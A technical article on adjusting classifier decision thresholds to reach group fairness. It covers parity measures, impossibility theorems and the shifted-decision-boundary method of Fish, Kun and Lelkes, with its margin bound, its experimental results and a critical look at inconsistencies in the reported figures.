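# Adjusting decision thresholds by confidence score to reach group parity, in fixed datasets and in data streams

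## Scores, thresholds and what group parity asks for

Threshold adjustment is a technique from algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Lenders, employers and courts often decide with the help of a classifier, a program that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from data about a person. Most classifiers give each person a score, and the decision-maker accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Threshold adjustment keeps the classifier the same but moves the cut-off for one or more groups until the groups fare alike on a chosen measure. As a cut-off moves, the people with scores nearest to it change outcome first. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and a decision-maker who satisfies one will usually violate another.

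### From features to a decision

A lender deciding on loan applications knows some features of each applicant, such as income, existing debts, length of credit history and missed payments. It also has records of past loans, with the same features and whether each loan was repaid or defaulted on. A learning algorithm uses those records to fit a function that turns a new applicant's features $x$ into a confidence score $s(x)$, here an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. Some classifiers produce a signed distance from a boundary instead of a probability, but most of what follows requires only that higher scores go with a higher chance of repayment. The lender grants the loan when $s(x) \geq t$, where $t$ is the decision threshold, or decision boundary.

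The right value of $t$ depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that if a bad loan and a lost good customer cost the same, the best rule accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. A lender who loses more on a default needs a higher cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider a lender that loses about four and a half times as much by lending to a defaulter as by turning away someone who would have repaid, so it breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment.

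The fictional figures below cover 500 applicants from a protected group (the group, defined by an attribute such as sex or race, whose treatment is at issue) and 1,000 other applicants. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, the classifier gives only four different scores. The scores are accurate for both groups. For example, 60% of the people who score 0.6 in each group repay.

| Score | Other applicants | of whom repay | Protected group | of whom repay |
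|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 150 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 230 |

A group's base rate is the share whose true outcome is positive, here the share who repay. It is 60% for the other applicants and 46% for the protected group. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts the top two rows, and each applicant falls into one of four categories, depending on the lender's decision and the applicant's true outcome.

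| | Other applicants | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, repays (true positive) | 500 | 140 |
| Loan, defaults (false positive) | 200 | 60 |
| No loan, would have repaid (false negative) | 100 | 90 |
| No loan, would have defaulted (true negative) | 200 | 210 |

A real lender never learns what the people in the bottom two rows would have done. The example pretends otherwise.

The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan. It is 83% among other applicants (500 of 600) and 61% in the protected group (140 of 230). The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get a loan. It is 50% among other applicants (200 of 400) and 22% in the protected group (60 of 270).

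### Four measures of parity

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a loan, $Y=1$ for repayment, and $G=1$ for the protected group, with $G=0$ for everyone else.

- Statistical parity, which some papers call demographic parity, holds when both groups get loans at the same rate: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=0)$. The lender accepts 40% of the protected group and 70% of the others, a gap of 30 points.
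- Equal opportunity, a term from Hardt, Price and Srebro, holds when the true positive rates match: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=0)$. The gap is 22 points.
- Predictive equality holds when the false positive rates match: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=0)$. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use this name for it. The gap is 28 points.
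- Equalized odds holds when both of those rates match: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=0)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$. The example misses it by 22 points on one rate and 28 on the other. Averaging the two, as Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) do in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives 25.

An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing who would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it, citing the discrimination assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as one example. But Hardt and colleagues think it is a poor definition of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as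 the acceptance rates were equal. It also rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ. A lender who granted loans to exactly the people who repay would accept 60% of one group and 46% of the other, and so violate parity.

Perfect decisions always satisfy the other three measures, but computing these measures requires trustworthy records of the true outcomes. Whether a person repaid a loan is fairly objective, while whether a past applicant deserved a job is much less so. If the old hiring decisions were discriminatory, a true positive rate computed from them will reflect that discrimination.

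### Why one cut-off gives unequal results

The lender in the example applied the same threshold to everyone, and a given score meant the same chance of repayment in both groups. The 30-percentage-point gap in acceptance arises entirely because 70% of the other applicants score above 0.5, compared with 40% of the protected group. A common threshold would produce equal acceptance only if the same share of each group scored above it.

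Real credit scores differ in the same way. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average score was 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black individuals, and the median Black individual fell below the cut-off for a conventional mortgage. Hardt and colleagues also found a gap among people who do not default. In 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Black non-defaulters were much less likely than White or Asian ones to clear 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans.

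Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not necessarily close these gaps. American credit-scoring algorithms are already barred from using race, and they still produce the gaps above. COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, also has no race input, yet it puts Black defendants in the high-risk category substantially more often.

Part of the trouble with deleting a sensitive attribute is that other features carry the same information, which researchers call redundant encoding. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, treat redlining, the refusal of business to whole neighbourhoods, as a well-known case. The features don't have to be very revealing individually. The textbook chapter by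 Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan gives the example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit reveals almost nothing about someone's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify it with high accuracy. If a classifier relied on the deleted attribute, retraining it on the remaining features tends to produce essentially the same classifier.

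The proxies can be deleted too, but many of them also predict the outcome, so deleting them makes the scores less accurate. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which can stand in for age but is also useful to an underwriter. Even a feature that matters only because it predicts repayment will produce unequal acceptance if the groups differ on it. In the fictional example, the gap exists even though the scores are accurate.

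### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender now also accepts members of the protected group who score 0.4. The lender then approves 350 of the group's 500 members, or 70%, so statistical parity holds exactly. The true positive rate in the protected group rises to 87%, against 83% for the others, and the false positive rate rises to 56%, against 50%. Both error-rate gaps are smaller than before, but they now run in the opposite direction.

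Better tuning would not help. A group's acceptance rate $q$ is tied to its base rate $p$ by a simple identity, which Bargh and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$q = p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$$

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their acceptance rates differ by $(p_0 - p_1)(TPR - FPR)$. The difference is zero only if the base rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ are equal or if $TPR = FPR$, in which case the lender accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers and does no better than choosing at random. If the lender in the example could hold both groups to a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 50%, it would still accept 70% of one group and 65% of the other.

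A different pair of measures caused the best-known quarrel in the field. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label from COMPAS. (The "positive" outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive hurts the person concerned.) Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups: similar shares of those who received it went on to reoffend. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value, or PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, using another identity:

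$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is each group's base rate. In the COMPAS data 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so $p/(1-p)$ is about 1.04 and 0.64 respectively, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high. Critics had objected that ProPublica set the high-risk cut-off too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained with a cut-off of 7.

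Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They looked at calibration (of the people with score 0.6, 60% have the positive outcome, in each group) together with two balance conditions: people with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with the negative outcome. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate $p$. Let $y$ be the average score of people with the positive outcome and $x$ that of the rest. Then

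$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

for each group, and balance means that $x$ and $y$ are the same in both. Two different values of $p$ give two different lines, which cross only at $x=0$, $y=1$, and that is perfect prediction. The lending example shows the failure: its scores are calibrated, and repayers average 0.67 among the other applicants but 0.57 in the protected group. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does not provide an escape, since a score that nearly meets all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

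*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result to three families of criteria: statistical parity (equal score distributions), equalized odds (equal score distributions given the true outcome), and calibration (equal meaning of a score across groups). When base rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score satisfies any two of them. Psychologists and statisticians debating educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

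American credit scores fail on both calibration and balance, in opposite directions. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of White individuals fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, so the score is too generous to Black borrowers by the calibration standard. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*, an article about the same research, reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment before and after, Black consumers score more than 30 points lower on average than White ones, so the score is too harsh on Black borrowers by the balance standard. Lowering their scores to improve calibration would make the balance problem worse.

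These theorems still allow a lender to equalize any one measure by itself, or to satisfy equalized odds, which constrains two rates. The lender therefore has to choose which measure to equalize before moving any cut-off. That choice is a judgement about what fairness means in lending, and data cannot settle it.

### Three places to intervene

After choosing, the lender can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting past cases or transforming features so that they reveal less about group membership. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes. Post-processing, which includes threshold adjustment, changes only the decisions of a finished model. This last approach is the least studied. A 2024 survey that Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite counted 123 publications on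 pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

The method is still attractive in practice because the lender does not need to retrain the model or know how it works, which matters when the score comes from an outside company. Hardt and colleagues point out that choosing the thresholds takes only aggregate statistics on scores, outcomes and groups. But to apply them, the lender must know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, so the method cannot be used if decisions must be blind to the protected attribute. The simplest version lowers the threshold for the protected group alone until acceptance rates match, and more general versions give each group its own threshold.

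## Shifting the boundary for one group until parity holds

Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, developed the one-group version of threshold adjustment and called it the shifted decision boundary (SDB). They considered cases where the training data are biased against a protected group, the outcome should be unrelated to group membership, and no unbiased labels are available to check against. They excluded cases where a legitimate factor explains part of the gap, such as when longer working hours account for some of a difference in pay.

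Under these assumptions a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the bias, so Fish and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that reach statistical parity. They measure bias as the acceptance rate of everyone else minus that of the protected group. An "error" in their results is a disagreement with a recorded label, which may itself be unfair.

### A signed score for each learner

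SDB requires a score whose sign gives the decision and whose size gives the confidence. Fish and colleagues worked out such a score, $\mathrm{conf}(x)$, for three learning algorithms. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the unmodified classifier accepts anyone with a positive score.

AdaBoost combines many weak rules, each only somewhat better than guessing. The weak rules here are decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a single cut-off. In each round the algorithm picks the stump with the lowest weighted error, then raises the weight of the cases that the stump got wrong, so that the next stump concentrates on them. After $T$ rounds (20 in these experiments) each stump $h_t$ votes +1 or −1 with a weight $\alpha_t$, and

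$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t}.$$

Suppose three stumps have weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the heaviest votes to accept. The score is $(0.5-0.7)/1.2$, or about −0.17, a narrow rejection. If all three voted to reject, the score would be −1.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates accepted from rejected cases with a flat surface, placed to leave the widest possible gap on either side. A kernel function defines the space the surface lies in, so the boundary can be curved in terms of the original features. A case's confidence is its signed distance from the surface. This distance has no upper limit, so a shift of 0.2 for an SVM is not comparable with a shift of 0.2 for AdaBoost.

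Logistic regression estimates a probability, $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the features, and accepts anyone above one half. Fish and colleagues define the classifier's confidence as this probability, but their rule assumes scores centred on zero. A probability is never negative, so an implementer who put it into the rule unchanged would accept the entire protected group at any positive shift. Subtracting one half first, or using $2\phi(z)-1$, which ranges from −1 to 1, corrects this. Both versions change the outcome for the same people, because who changes depends only on the order of the scores within the group.

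### The rule and the search

For a shift $\lambda$, the new classifier is

$$h_\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in the protected group and } \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge -\lambda \\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{conf}(x)) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Decisions outside the protected group stay the same, and when $\lambda$ is positive, nobody inside it loses a positive decision. Total acceptances therefore rise, which is a problem for a decision-maker with a fixed number of places or a fixed budget. Hardt, Price and Srebro's approach sets a threshold for every group, which gives more flexibility to handle such limits.

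The decision-maker also chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and SDB takes the $\lambda$ with the lowest error among those that bring the bias within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The search takes little compute because decisions change only when the cut-off passes somebody's score. It is enough to sort the rejected members of the protected group from the highest score down and accept them one at a time, keeping a running count of acceptances and errors. Each acceptance lowers the bias a little, so the shifts that satisfy the tolerance form one unbroken range. In a data stream, the search has to be repeated as cases arrive. In their experiments, Fish and colleagues picked the shift that gave exact parity on the training data.

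For example, a lender accepts 6 of 10 applicants outside the protected group. The 10 applicants in the protected group have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05, −0.15, −0.2, −0.35, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.8, so the lender accepts three of them. Of the seven rejected, the two at −0.05 and −0.35 would have repaid. The table shows the effect of lowering the cut-off.

| Shift $\lambda$ | Accepted in protected group | Bias | Change in errors |
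|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 30 points | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 10 | 20 points | −1 |
| 0.15 | 5 of 10 | 10 points | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 of 10 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.35 | 7 of 10 | −10 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | −20 points | +1 |

Exact parity requires $\lambda = 0.2$. The lender then accepts the person at −0.05, who repays, and the two at −0.15 and −0.2, who default, for a net increase of one error. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender could avoid this increase by stopping at 0.15 or going on to 0.35. Both options give the same error, but the protected group is 10 points behind at 0.15 and 10 points ahead at 0.35.

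Now suppose the lender ignores the scores and approves each rejected member of the protected group at random with probability 3/7. On average three people change outcome, as before. Five of the seven rejected members are defaulters and two are repayers, so the expected number of extra errors is $3 \times (5/7 - 2/7) = 9/7$, or about 1.29. Parity also holds only on average, and the chance that exactly three people are approved is about 29%. The applicant at −0.8 has the same 43% chance of a loan as the applicant at −0.05.

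### Why the people nearest the boundary go first

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on cases they are unsure about. Fish and colleagues plotted AdaBoost's scores on census data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000, and found that the scores of misclassified cases clustered around zero. The classifier put the vast majority of women in the low-income class, and most of the women it misclassified were close to the boundary.

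If the score is an accurate probability, a rejected applicant with score $p$ would repay with probability $p$. Rejecting this person is a mistake with probability $p$ and accepting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so switching from rejection to acceptance adds $1-2p$ expected errors, which is 0.2 at $p=0.4$ and 0.6 at $p=0.2$. In the fictional lending example with 500 protected applicants, the lender reached parity by accepting all 150 people who scored 0.4. That added 90 defaulters and 60 repayers, a net increase of 30 errors. Accepting 150 of the 300 rejected applicants at random would have added 105 defaulters and 45 repayers on average, a net increase of 60 errors.

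The prediction for these people also depends partly on which model the lender happened to train. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the set of all models with about the same accuracy on a task. They derived the probability that a given person's prediction changes between two such models. The predictions that tend to change are those for people near the boundary.

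Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, give a different reason for starting at the boundary. They suppose that a decision-maker forms a score $m$ on merit, then adds or subtracts a fixed amount $b$ depending on the person's group. The bias changes the outcome only for people whose $m$ is within $b$ of the cut-off, so the people it has harmed are in that range.

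Their own method relabels everyone within a band around the boundary. A protected-group member whose estimated probability is at least $0.5-\eta$ gets the positive decision, and a member of the favoured group at or below $0.5+\eta$ gets the negative one. Unlike SDB, this also takes acceptances away from the favoured group.

These two reasons are in tension, because the error argument treats recorded outcomes, such as a default or a low salary, as correct, while Kamiran and colleagues' model implies that some of the records near the boundary are wrong. If they are, part of SDB's apparent loss of accuracy comes from correcting old mistakes. Fish and colleagues' data can't be used to measure how large that part is.

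### The margin bound

Fish and colleagues also give a theorem about how much error the shift can add. It builds on *Boosting the margin* (1997), in which Schapire, Freund and colleagues set out to explain why boosting keeps improving after it stops making mistakes on its training data. On a letter-recognition dataset, boosted decision trees made no training errors after five rounds, but their error on new cases fell from 8.4% at round 5 to 3.1% at round 1,000.

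The explanation depends on the margin, $y \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a weighted vote between −1 and 1 and $y$ is the true label, +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the vote is right and large when the vote is right by a wide majority. About 7.7% of the training cases had a margin below 0.5 at round 5, and none did by round 100. Small changes in the voting weights won't change the predicted label of a case with a large margin.

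The theorem of Schapire and colleagues says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training cases, every weighted vote satisfies the following for every $\theta > 0$:

$$P_D[y f(x) \le 0] \;\le\; P_S[y f(x) \le \theta] + \mathrm{err}(m)$$

The left side is the error rate on new cases from the same distribution $D$. $P_S[y f(x) \le \theta]$ is the share of the training sample that the vote gets wrong, or gets right by no more than $\theta$. The term $\mathrm{err}(m)$ is a penalty for learning from a finite sample. Up to a constant factor, it is

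$$\mathrm{err}(m) = \sqrt{\frac{d \log^2(m/d) + \theta^2 \log(1/\delta)}{m\,\theta^2}}.$$

The penalty shrinks with more data and grows with $d$, the VC dimension of the individual voters, which measures how flexible they are. It doesn't depend on the number of voters, so it is no larger after a thousand rounds than after five.

For SDB, let $T$ be the members of the protected group in the training sample whose scores lie between $-\lambda$ and $-\theta$. These are the people whom the shift moves across the boundary from a distance of at least $\theta$. Then

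$$P_D[y h_\lambda(x) \le 0] \le P_T[y\,\mathrm{conf}(x) \ge -\theta]\,P_S[x \in T] + P_{S \setminus T}[y\,\mathrm{conf}(x) \le \theta]\,P_S[x \notin T] + \max(\mathrm{err}(|T|), \mathrm{err}(|S \setminus T|)).$$

Apart from ties at exactly $-\theta$, $P_T[y\,\mathrm{conf}(x) \ge -\theta]$ is the share of $T$ whose recorded label is negative, and so the share that the shift gets wrong. Multiplying by $P_S[x \in T]$ gives these errors as a share of the whole sample. In the ten-person example, with $\theta = 0.1$ and the other ten applicants included, $T$ contains the people at −0.15 and −0.2. Both defaulted, so the product is $1 \times 2/20 = 0.1$.

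$P_{S \setminus T}[y\,\mathrm{conf}(x) \le \theta]$ is the original margin term for everyone outside $T$, weighted by how many of them there are. It already counts everyone whose score is within $\theta$ of zero, on either side, as an error, so moving the person at −0.05 across the boundary adds nothing to the bound. When $\lambda$ is smaller than $\theta$, $T$ is empty and the shift doesn't change the sample part of the bound. As $\lambda$ grows beyond $\theta$, the bound rises in proportion to the share of the protected group that the shift moves across the boundary from scores more than $\theta$ away from zero.

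The proof applies the theorem of Schapire and colleagues separately to the people in $T$ and to the rest, and the bound uses the larger of the two penalties, so a small $T$ makes the bound loose. If the unstated constant is 1, with $d=2$, $\theta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.79 for 30,000 cases and about 5.5 for 100 people in $T$, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound describes how error grows with the shift, but it does not predict an error rate that a lender could use for planning.

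The theorem also applies only to weighted votes such as AdaBoost, not to SVMs or logistic regression. It bounds error against the recorded labels, which Fish and colleagues assume to be biased. It doesn't guarantee that parity on the training data will carry over to new people, or limit how large $\lambda$ must be to reach parity. If the classifier is confident about most of the protected people it rejects, the shift has to be large and the bound guarantees little. Finally, the theorem requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

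### How it did on three datasets

Fish and colleagues tested SDB on three public datasets, splitting each at random into training, test and model-selection parts and averaging over 10 repetitions.

- Census Income has 48,842 American adults from the 1994 census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women are the protected group. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women were above the line, so the bias in the data is 19 points.
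- German credit has 1,000 people with a good or bad credit rating. People under 25 are the protected group: 59% of them have a good rating, against 72% of the rest.
- Singles has 3,653 unmarried respondents to a marketing survey. The task is to predict whether household income exceeds $25,000, the protected attribute is gender, and the bias is about 10 points.

They compared SDB with the unmodified learners, random relabelling and random massaging. Random relabelling, the lottery from the ten-person example, accepts each rejected member of the protected group with the same probability, set so that the expected bias is zero. Random massaging randomly changes negative training labels in the protected group to positive until the training data reach parity, then trains a classifier on them. These are the Census results.

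| Learner | Measure | Unmodified | SDB | Random relabelling | Random massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | error | 0.153 | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| | bias | 0.186 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression | error | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.208 | 0.181 |
| | bias | 0.197 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| SVM | error | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.174 |
| | bias | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.080 |

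With AdaBoost, SDB removed practically all of an 18.6-point gap and raised error by 2.9 points. Random relabelling achieved about the same result but raised error by 5.5 points. With logistic regression, SDB raised error by 3.2 points and random relabelling by 6.0. With the SVM, the increases were 4.0 and 5.4 points.

About 24% of the people in the Census data earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicted "no" for everyone would have an error of 0.24 and no bias. The relevant range of error is therefore 0.15 to 0.24, and random relabelling loses more than half of the unmodified classifier's improvement over always predicting "no".

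Fish and colleagues also took the results of earlier fairness methods from the original publications, because they couldn't get the code. Most of these methods had errors above 20% on the Census data. The exception was a decision tree modified by its designers to avoid discrimination, which had an error of 0.160, lower than any version of SDB, and a bias of 0.009. Fish and colleagues defend SDB by writing that its bias varied at least ten times less between runs than the tree's, but the standard deviations they report are 0.015 for the tree and between 0.007 and 0.011 for SDB. *Fair boosting*, a companion case study that applied the same shift to AdaBoost alone, claims that SDB beat the state of the art on the Census data, which the fuller comparison doesn't support either.

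On German credit, the results show little difference between SDB and random relabelling. Random relabelling had a lower error than SDB with all three learners. With AdaBoost, random relabelling had an error of 0.243, below the unmodified classifier's 0.260, though it left more bias than SDB did. Fish and colleagues attribute these results to the size of the dataset, and the variation between runs supports this explanation. For logistic regression with SDB, the standard deviation of the bias was 0.219, larger than the bias the method was meant to remove.

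Kun posted the code as j2kun (2016), *Code and experiments for "A confidence-based approach for balancing fairness and accuracy"*, and its documentation includes a sample run on this dataset. In that run, the best shift for logistic regression is −0.19, with a test error of 0.258. If the shift is a cut-off on the predicted probability minus one half, a young applicant needs about a 31% chance of being a good risk, while an older one needs 50%.

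On the German credit data, the SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which worked on the other datasets, overfitted so badly that it gave almost everyone the same confidence. SDB fails in that case because any shift changes the decision for nobody or nearly everybody. Fish and colleagues switched to a linear kernel to get usable scores.

Fish and colleagues single out SDB with logistic regression as the best performer on Singles, but the error, bias and resilience values printed for that combination (0.2745, 0.0034 and 0.8596) are identical to those printed for AdaBoost with SDB on German credit. At least one set is almost certainly a copying mistake. The random relabelling figures are also odd. The method sets its flipping probability to bring the expected bias to zero, yet on Singles the bias more than doubled with every learner, reaching 0.30 for logistic regression. The AdaBoost and SVM results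 still favour SDB. With the SVM, it reduced bias from 0.055 to 0.011 without increasing error.

Regardless of these comparisons, shifting the boundary makes it easier to adjust the balance between error and bias. Methods that build fairness into training usually require the user to choose a trade-off setting beforehand and retrain to change it. Fish and colleagues tried one such method, replacing AdaBoost's stumps with ones chosen to minimize error plus bias. On the Census data it had an error of 0.186 and still left a bias of 0.068, with no easy way to adjust the balance. With SDB, the user trains once and then plots error against bias for every possible shift. In many of those plots, bias falls substantially before error starts to rise, so a decision-maker could accept partial parity with little added error.

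### A lottery can reach parity

Random relabelling uses no information about the person it accepts, so it would be hard to defend as a fair way to hand out loans. In the AdaBoost experiment on the Census data, it still reduced the bias to 0.009, with a lower error (0.208) than several published fairness methods. One of those methods, which learns a representation of the data that hides group membership, had a slightly smaller bias (0.002) but a higher error (0.230). A reviewer who looked only at error and bias could reasonably choose random relabelling.

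Statistical parity constrains how many people in each group get a positive decision, but not which people. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives examples of how a hostile decision-maker could exploit this. An employer might deliberately accept unqualified members of a group to "justify" future discrimination against it. An advertiser might show a product equally often to both groups, but choose people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes how an employer can build the same kind of bad track record for women by hiring carefully among men and at random among women. Parity holds, but the women hired tend to perform worse.

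Methods designed in good faith also disagree about whom to accept. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) tuned several fairness methods to similar accuracy and parity on five datasets, then compared whose decisions each one changed. Fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them, and on a credit dataset the overlap among the parity methods was under 2%. Acceptance rates also differed. On the Census data, one method reached parity while accepting about 17% of people, and reject-option relabelling reached it while accepting about 9%, mostly by turning down men.

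Random massaging is less foolish than it looks, which may be why it did almost as well as SDB on the Census data. Suppose a woman with features $x$ has a chance $p$ of a positive label, and the lottery turns each negative label among women positive with probability $r$. A classifier that learns the new data well will estimate her chance as $p + r(1-p)$. That exceeds one half exactly when

$$p \ge \frac{1/2 - r}{1-r}.$$

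Training on randomly altered labels therefore amounts, in the ideal case, to lowering the threshold for women. Parity in the Census labels needs $r \approx 0.22$, which gives a threshold of about 0.36. That threshold may not equalize the classifier's acceptance rates, and in the experiments random massaging left a bias of 3 to 8 points. SDB searches directly for the threshold that equalizes them.

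### Resilience to random bias

Fish and colleagues wanted a test that would distinguish SDB from the lottery. Nobody knows the correct labels in real biased data, so they create the bias themselves and therefore know which labels are correct. They call the measure resilience to random bias (RRB).

1. Take a dataset with labels $l(x)$ and give each person an extra feature $b$, 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The people with $b=0$ are the artificial protected group.
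2. For each person with $b=0$ and a positive label, change the label to negative with probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. The experiments used $\eta = 0.2$.
3. Train the algorithm on the altered data, including any fairness correction, to get a classifier $h$.
4. Measure how often $h$ gives the original, correct label to people in the artificial group whose label was positive:

$$\mathrm{RRB}_\eta = P[h(x,b) = l(x) \mid b=0,\; l(x)=1].$$

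On the Census data, the unmodified AdaBoost classifier had an RRB of 0.437. Random relabelling raised it to 0.466 and SDB to 0.546. The ordering was the same for logistic regression (0.465, 0.470 and 0.540). So at similar levels of error and bias, SDB gave the positive decision to more of the people who deserved it, which is the difference Fish and colleagues hoped RRB would detect. On the German credit data the difference was much smaller, and with AdaBoost, random relabelling had a slightly higher RRB than SDB (0.863 against 0.860).

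Two of the Census RRB values differ between the paper's summary of RRB and its detailed results. For the SVM with random relabelling, the values are 0.2821 and 0.2926, a difference too small to affect the comparison. For AdaBoost with the modified stumps, they are 0.5174 and 0.4321. This difference matters more, because one value puts the method close to SDB and the other puts it slightly below AdaBoost with no correction. The Singles value that repeats the German credit result is 0.8596, for logistic regression with SDB. All other Singles values lie between 0.19 and 0.41.

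RRB is also weak as a standalone measure because it is the true positive rate of the artificial group, so a classifier that accepted everybody would score a perfect 1. It is informative only alongside the error rate, and only when comparing methods that accept similar numbers of people. Fish and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement, arguing that an algorithm that can't recover from mild, random bias is unlikely to cope with worse kinds.

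The test suits SDB very well. If someone's true chance of a positive label is $p$, the tampering lowers it to $(1-\eta)p$, which is $0.8p$ in the experiments. A classifier that learns this accurately and keeps a cut-off of one half will wrongly reject everyone in the artificial group with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.625. Lowering the group's cut-off to 0.4 corrects all of these rejections. Because the artificial group is a random half of the population, 0.4 is also the cut-off that equalizes acceptance rates, so the search for parity will find it. Under ideal conditions, SDB therefore repairs this kind of damage completely. It cannot do the same for bias that affects some members of a group more than others, because a single shift treats everyone in the group alike.

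Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied nearly the same one-sided tampering in theory, and their results raise the question of whether parity is the right target. They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in each. They then corrupt the training data by randomly turning positive labels in the disadvantaged group negative and randomly removing cases with positive labels. They prove that, within certain limits on the noise and the size of the groups, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the corrupted data is the best classifier for the uncorrupted data. Requiring statistical parity or equalized odds instead recovers that classifier under narrower conditions.

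Random damage to the positive cases leaves a random sample of them behind. The best classifier's true positive rate on that sample is the same as on the full set, so it still passes the equal opportunity test. But if positive cases go missing from one group, the classifier's acceptance rate for that group falls in the remaining data, and a parity requirement would rule out the best classifier because of a gap that doesn't exist in the real population. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) contains a stronger version of the equal opportunity result and a counterpart for parity.

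### From parity to equal opportunity

Iosifidis, Fetahu and Ntoutsi (2020) also moved the boundary for one group in *FAE* (fairness-aware ensemble), but they aimed for equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates in both groups. A classifier that rejects everyone meets this target because both rates are zero. Under class imbalance, when positive outcomes are much rarer than negative ones, it also has a low error rate. They suspected that several published methods had achieved low discrimination scores partly by accepting hardly anyone. They therefore measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is only 50% for a classifier that rejects everyone.

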